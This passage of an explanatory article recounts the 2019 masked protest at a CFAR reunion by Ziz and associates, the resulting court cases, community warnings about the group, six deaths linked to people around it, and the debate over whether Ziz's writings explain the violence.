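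The protesters yelled when deputies handcuffed them, would not fully identify themselves and, in the lieutenant's words, spoke "an incoherent language". The police had to identify them from their fingerprints. They were Ziz, Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Somni Leatham.

Deputies also found a leaflet, and SFist's *Four People in Guy Fawkes Masks Scare Sonoma Retreat* (2019) quotes part of it. The protesters wrote that CFAR did not "appreciably develop novel rationality/mental tech", despite its website's claims. They also thought events had long since refuted CFAR's founding premise that people lacked the tools to think.

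Their complaint about the lack of new techniques had support from inside CFAR. Duncan, who worked there from 2015 to 2018 and ran its main workshops for about two of those years, later wrote that CFAR had published no substantially new content in his last year or, as far as he knew, in the three years after. He considered this "really really bad". He had joined several attempts to restart development and met no resistance, but nobody made it a priority. Duncan had also worked at MIRI, and objected to people treating two "extremely different institutions" as one. Ziz treated them as one when she wrote of "MIRICFAR", and so took a grievance about MIRI's money to a gathering of CFAR's alumni.

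### Who reported a gun?

Early reports conflicted on basic facts. Sweeney (2019) wrote in *Incoherent protesters in Guy Fawkes masks barricade California campground, cops say* that police were called out at 6 p.m. and that a bystander had reported seeing a gun. The Healdsburg Tribune's *Weird goings on at Westminster Woods* contradicts itself on the number of arrests.

| Account | People involved | Source of the alarm |
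|---|---|---|
| The Press Democrat, the day after | Four in jail; police released a fifth, who had abandoned the plan | Camp staff who believed they had seen a firearm |
| Sonoma County Sheriff's Office, three days after | Four arrested; police released a fifth, who had said he was a reporter | Camp staff called; no name for whoever reported the gun |
| The Healdsburg Tribune | "Five men" arrested in the opening line, four further down | Camp employees |
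| Danielson, in 2026 | Danielson, Ziz and two others | Someone who made a false report of a firearm |

The numbers differ because deputies detained five people but arrested four. The fifth man's identity is less clear. The lieutenant first described him as a protester who had changed his mind, but the later statement says only that he had claimed to be a reporter and had committed no crime. According to a later reconstruction, police also mistook a maintenance worker for another protester, armed with a hatchet, and sent in the SWAT team after they had arrested the four.

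The protesters accused CFAR's staff of "swatting" them, which means making a false emergency report to send armed police after someone. The report of a gun was apparently wrong, but according to most accounts the call came from the camp's employees, who had no part in the quarrel. They had just seen masked people in robes block both exits while children were on the site, and could easily have made an honest mistake. No account shows that anyone at CFAR made the report or that the caller knew it was false.

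Danielson describes the plan as a "peaceful but annoying protest" at which Danielson would give talks on subjects that included mental techniques, camper vans designed for intellectual work, and how the community could do more to make AI turn out well. Some people at the reunion felt threatened by the masks and robes. Adam Scholl, one of the organisers, told alumni it would be "totally reasonable" to stay away, but SFist reports that he too called the episode "aggressive but non-violent protest theatre". The reunion resumed the next day. Dan guessed that the four had wanted a dramatic event to attract attention.

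The four may well have intended both the talks and the drama. Deputies found a written plan that could show what they intended, but the sheriff's statement does not quote it. Whatever the intent, people trapped behind a truck by masked strangers had no way of knowing that a talk on camper vans was planned.

### The court cases

Police arrested the four on suspicion of the felonies of child endangerment, false imprisonment and conspiracy. The lesser charges were resisting arrest, trespassing, and wearing a mask while committing a crime. Bail was $50,000 each. According to the LessWrong wiki, within days prosecutors reduced some of the felonies to misdemeanours and bail fell to $10,000 for some of the group.

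Danielson alleges being sexually assaulted and tortured by police after the arrests. In a federal civil rights suit for damages against Sonoma County, the protesters claimed that officers had wrongfully arrested them, used excessive force, withheld medication and mocked them for being transgender. The court dismissed the suit, but the dismissal does not in itself establish what happened in custody.

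The criminal case lasted more than six years. Danielson, who broke with the others in March 2022 and stayed away from California for fear of death threats, returned in 2025 to deal with it. By Danielson's account, the two most serious charges were too weak to bring to trial. In 2026 Danielson pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges of trespassing, conspiracy, wearing a mask and resisting arrest, and the court passed sentence that April. A no-contest plea allows a court to convict without an admission of guilt. Danielson regrets the protest but still denies having broken the law.

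Borhanian died in November 2022, before the case was resolved. Police in Pennsylvania found in January 2023 that Ziz was wanted on a California warrant, and she has been in custody in Maryland on other charges since February 2025. Leatham is awaiting trial in California in a separate case. As of December 2026, Danielson's was the only known conviction over the protest.

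## From a community warning to criminal cases

After the protest at Westminster Woods, an anonymous website, zizians.info, called Ziz and her friends "Zizians", a name they had not chosen. In a guide on the site, Apollo Mojave counted at least nine people who endorsed Ziz's ideas and were friends with one another, and urged readers not to join them. The press and police began using the name in 2025. That February, officers in Maryland found Ziz and two others living in box trucks and described them as having "ties with the Zizians Cult", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

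### The guide

Mojave wrote the guide mainly for researchers working on the risks of AI. According to Mojave, Ziz offered them "mental tech" that would help them build an all-powerful AI based on altruism, which Mojave took to mean rewarding people Ziz liked and hurting people she didn't. Mojave accuses her of urging recruits to leave trusted friends, relatives and partners. Mojave also says she unsettled recruits by telling those who identified as good that their hidden half was evil, and those who professed no morals that half of them was a saint.

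The guide is most reliable where it quotes Ziz or the protesters directly. It quotes her remark that she spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks", a reference to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. It also quotes the protest flyer: "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". Mojave thinks this covers anyone who works towards superhuman AI without being vegan. The line promises punishment without specifying who would carry it out or when. The claim that Ziz wanted trials for meat-eaters has weaker support, since Mojave admits that Ziz did not write about such trials publicly. Mojave supports the charge that Ziz isolated recruits by citing another blogger, who wrote that Ziz had tried to break up a happy marriage so that one partner could spend more time saving the world.

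Elsewhere in the guide, Mojave relies on unnamed sources. A reader of the blog who had explored the hemisphere theory with Ziz died by suicide in 2018, and Ziz later wrote that the reader had not practised unihemispheric sleep correctly. Mojave and other critics allege that the practice and sessions with Ziz contributed to the death, but nobody has proved the cause.

Mojave worried about manipulation, but the guide does not predict any killings. Mojave was perhaps most alarmed that Ziz seemed indifferent to the felony conspiracy charge that followed the protest.

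### The LessWrong warning of 2023

In 2023 someone copied an anonymous post to LessWrong warning that some people in the rationalist community were worried about physical attacks by Ziz and some of her associates. The author had talked to many people but expected to have got some facts wrong, and promised to correct them. The author asked for even minor information, which might form a clearer picture when combined, and told readers to consider what they should do both if their best guesses were right and if they were wrong.

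One commenter had known one of the associates some years earlier and remembered a sensitive person who went out of their way to avoid harming anyone. Another commenter suggested that Ziz's techniques could bring out a second personality with very different traits. A third objected that this reasoning would turn evidence of someone's good character into a reason to suspect them.

Others argued about whether the blog itself was dangerous. One person thought it was safe to read the blog but not to debate Ziz in person for a long time, because an overwhelmed listener could lose track of how she had redefined ordinary words. Another found the posts so absurd that they could not see why anyone was tempted. Someone who had been tempted replied that a trusted friend in the community had recommended the blog. This reader was horrified at first but kept going, believing that a rational person ought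 to take it seriously. The friend soon withdrew the recommendation, but by then the reader was hooked.

A reviewer later advised against including the warning in LessWrong's selection of the best posts of 2023, saying nobody would have much reason to read it in 2025 unless Ziz got back into the news. Another user quoted the remark after the shooting in Vermont in January 2025.

### Six deaths

Investigators have linked people around Ziz to six deaths in four incidents. As of December 2026, no one was known to have been convicted over any of them.

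| Date and place | Who died | Who faces charges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, 31, shot by her landlord, Curtis Lind | Somni Leatham and one other person, for Borhanian's murder |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Rita Zajko, 69, and Richard Zajko, 72, shot at home | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, for first-degree murder, conspiracy and burglary |
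| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind, stabbed outside his property | A 22-year-old data scientist, for murder |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, 44, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, both shot | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's murder; no known charge over Bauckholt's death |

Lind had let members of the group live on a lot he owned in Vallejo. By his account, they called him over in November 2022 to fix a water leak, hit him on the head and stabbed him about fifty times, blinding him in one eye. He then shot two of them, killing Borhanian. Under California law, people who take part in a violent felony can be charged with murder over a resulting death, even if the intended victim fired the shot. The trial of the two defendants has been delayed repeatedly because one was medically unfit, and is now due to start in January 2027. Lind would have been an important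 witness, and prosecutors allege that the man accused of killing him wanted to stop him from testifying.

The Pennsylvania charges came in June 2026, three and a half years after the deaths. A neighbour's doorbell camera had recorded a car arriving at the Zajkos' house at about 11:29 p.m., followed by a high voice that seemed to shout "Mom". Prosecutors say that Rita Zajko had texted her estranged daughter a few hours earlier, trying to make peace. "We don't have a smoking gun," the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, said in remarks quoted by VTDigger (2026). He said that the case had been assembled piece by piece, and that he was certain the daughter was in the house and had arranged the deaths with others, whom his office had not identified. Prosecutors also allege that she drafted a list of mistakes made during the killings, according to Law&Crime. The list will be much stronger evidence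 than the recording if they can show that she wrote it and that it refers to these deaths.

Zajko denies any involvement. In court filings she has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. Police arrived two days after the deaths and found two shell casings near the bodies but no gun, which counts against a murder-suicide unless someone had already removed the gun.

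In Vermont, Maland had stopped Bauckholt and Youngblut's car on a motorway for an immigration check. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at least twice, and that Bauckholt tried to draw another. At least one agent fired at the pair, and Youngblut survived with injuries. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty, and the government is seeking the death penalty. The case had no trial date in June 2026. In September the court held its first hearing in more than a year, about the evidence prosecutors must hand over to the defence.

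Zajko also faces a federal charge in Vermont. Prosecutors allege that she lied to buy guns and that she gave Youngblut one of the guns used in the shooting. She had not appeared in court there by June 2026, because she was already in jail in Maryland.

### The charges against Ziz

Prosecutors have not charged Ziz with any of the six deaths. In January 2023, police investigating the Zajko killings found her at a hotel in Pennsylvania. Borhanian had reported her drowned in a boating accident the previous August. Prosecutors charged Ziz with disorderly conduct and obstructing the investigation, and the court released her before trial. She missed a hearing that December, and a judge issued a warrant for her arrest.

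On 16 February 2025, police arrested Ziz, Zajko and Daniel Blank on private land in Frostburg, Maryland, after the owner complained. That July, court records listed 12 state charges against Ziz, 17 against Zajko and 15 against Blank, with possible penalties of three months to 20 years, according to VTDigger (2025). The charges include trespassing, gun offences, hindering a police officer, and possessing LSD with intent to deliver it.

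The three asked for a joint trial, and a judge allowed them to work together on their defence, according to WTOP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026). Jury selection was due to begin in February 2026, but the court postponed it to June after Zajko dismissed her lawyer, briefly represented herself and then hired another, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Blank has since left jail on $15,000 bail, Fine Day Radio reports, while the court held Ziz and Zajko without bail. The state charges were still pending on 25 June 2026, and no verdict or plea has become public since.

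In a separate federal case, a grand jury indicted Ziz in June 2025 on a charge of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive from justice, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. The US Department of Justice noted in its announcement that an indictment "is merely an allegation". At her first appearance, in November 2025, Ziz pleaded not guilty and denounced the case as part of a "genocide" against transgender people, according to The Banner.

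In March 2026, Ziz's lawyer, Gary Proctor, told the court that she might be mentally incompetent to stand trial. He said that she equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring (CP24, 2026). Judge James Bredar ordered a psychiatric evaluation. Ziz told him that Proctor had a conflict of interest and that she wanted to represent herself. In November she was allowed to, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). A court cannot let a defendant who is incompetent to stand trial represent herself, so Bredar had presumably found her competent by then.

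### The dispute over the blog's influence

People who trace the violence to the blog's doctrine usually start with its rule of never giving in. A LessWrong user who had read the posts in order thought they began as fairly standard, sometimes insightful essays and grew steadily more hostile, until Ziz seemed to regard retaliation as a moral duty. Another pointed to her post about Rationalist Fleet, in which she describes a conflict with a housemate she accused of violence. Ziz thought she was obliged not to let him gain from aggression meant to drive her out of her home. After leaving, she considered going back in the early hours to destroy his car.

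This is good evidence that Ziz applied the rule to private quarrels that had nothing to do with animals or AI, and did so years before the first of the six deaths. It is much weaker evidence about the killings, because Ziz is not one of the people accused of them. To connect the rule to the killings, a prosecutor or biographer would need to show that the accused had accepted the rule and acted on it. News reports seldom try to show this. The San Mateo Daily Journal, for example, describes a group who "appear to share radical beliefs" on veganism, gender and AI, and then lists the deaths, leaving readers to infer a connection.

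Veganism explains little by itself. Neither Ziz's campaign for animals nor her quarrel with CFAR and MIRI would have made likely targets of the four people who died outside her circle. One commenter on LessWrong noted that the attacks did nothing for animals and that none of the victims worked on a factory farm. Another answered that a commitment to escalate can turn any conflict violent, including one with a landlord. That is true, but nearly every killing involves a conflict, so the theory that this commitment led to the deaths is hard to refute. The theory fits the Vermont shooting best. If the prosecutors are right about who fired first, a person who had sworn never to surrender might have acted that way, but so might anyone who was armed and terrified of arrest.

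The prosecutors' explanations are more ordinary. Members of the group allegedly stopped paying Lind rent during the pandemic, and he sued them for what they owed. He began carrying a pistol after one of them allegedly threatened him with a knife. Prosecutors allege that he was killed in 2025 to silence him as a witness, a common motive in criminal cases. In Pennsylvania, Rouse said it was difficult to say what the "tipping point" had been. None of these cases, as prosecutors have publicly described them, depends on anything Ziz wrote. But unpaid rent explains only why the two sides were in conflict. Many rent disputes end without a stabbing, so something else must account for the violence, and the rule of never giving in is still a possible explanation.

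Isolation is another possible explanation, because people who hear only from one another have fewer chances to find out that an idea is mad, whoever it came from. Bauckholt and Youngblut had reportedly cut off contact with their friends, one in the autumn of 2023 and the other in May 2024, and Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year when they died. A CFAR employee said that Ziz sought out vulnerable, isolated people, which matches Mojave's earlier complaint that Ziz separated recruits from their families and friends. But the dates alone don't establish whether Ziz had anything to do with these breaks.

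The evidence for mental illness is weaker. Some LessWrong users diagnosed Ziz from her prose, which is unreliable. Proctor's request concerned her ability to follow a gun case in 2026, and the delays in California concerned a defendant's fitness for trial, so neither is evidence of anyone's state of mind at the time of a killing.

Other writers blame the wider community. *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (Read, 2025) calls Rationalism a "breeding ground" for cult-like groups. Brennan's interviews with people from several such offshoots support the view that Ziz's circle was not an isolated case. The man accused of killing Lind dictated a statement to reporters, addressed to Yudkowsky, describing himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

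A LessWrong user defended the community's ideas by arguing that people who think an exotic decision theory requires them to behave radically differently from ordinary people have usually misunderstood it. That may be a fair defence of the theory, but Read's complaint is about the people who gather around such ideas. The reader who kept studying Ziz out of a sense of intellectual duty is a small piece of evidence for Read's view. But a great many people have absorbed the same ideas about AI and decision theory without hurting anyone, and rationalists themselves barred Ziz from events and published the early warnings.

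Those accused deny that they are a cult. *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports that Zajko issued a 20-page handwritten statement from jail in April 2025, in which she accused the press of printing speculation as fact. "My friends and I aren't a murder cult and haven't murdered 6 people," she wrote. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that Ziz's lawyers have told the court she rejects both the word "Zizian" and the idea that her circle is a cult. Zajko says the three were arrested in Maryland to keep them from clearing Youngblut's name, but the police went to the property because its owner had complained.

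The defendants have an obvious interest in making these denials, but the authorities' description of Ziz as the "apparent leader" of an "extremist group" still needs its own evidence. The three lived together and later planned a joint defence, which shows that they were close, as Zajko does not dispute, but not that Ziz gave orders. Ziz is not charged with ordering a killing.
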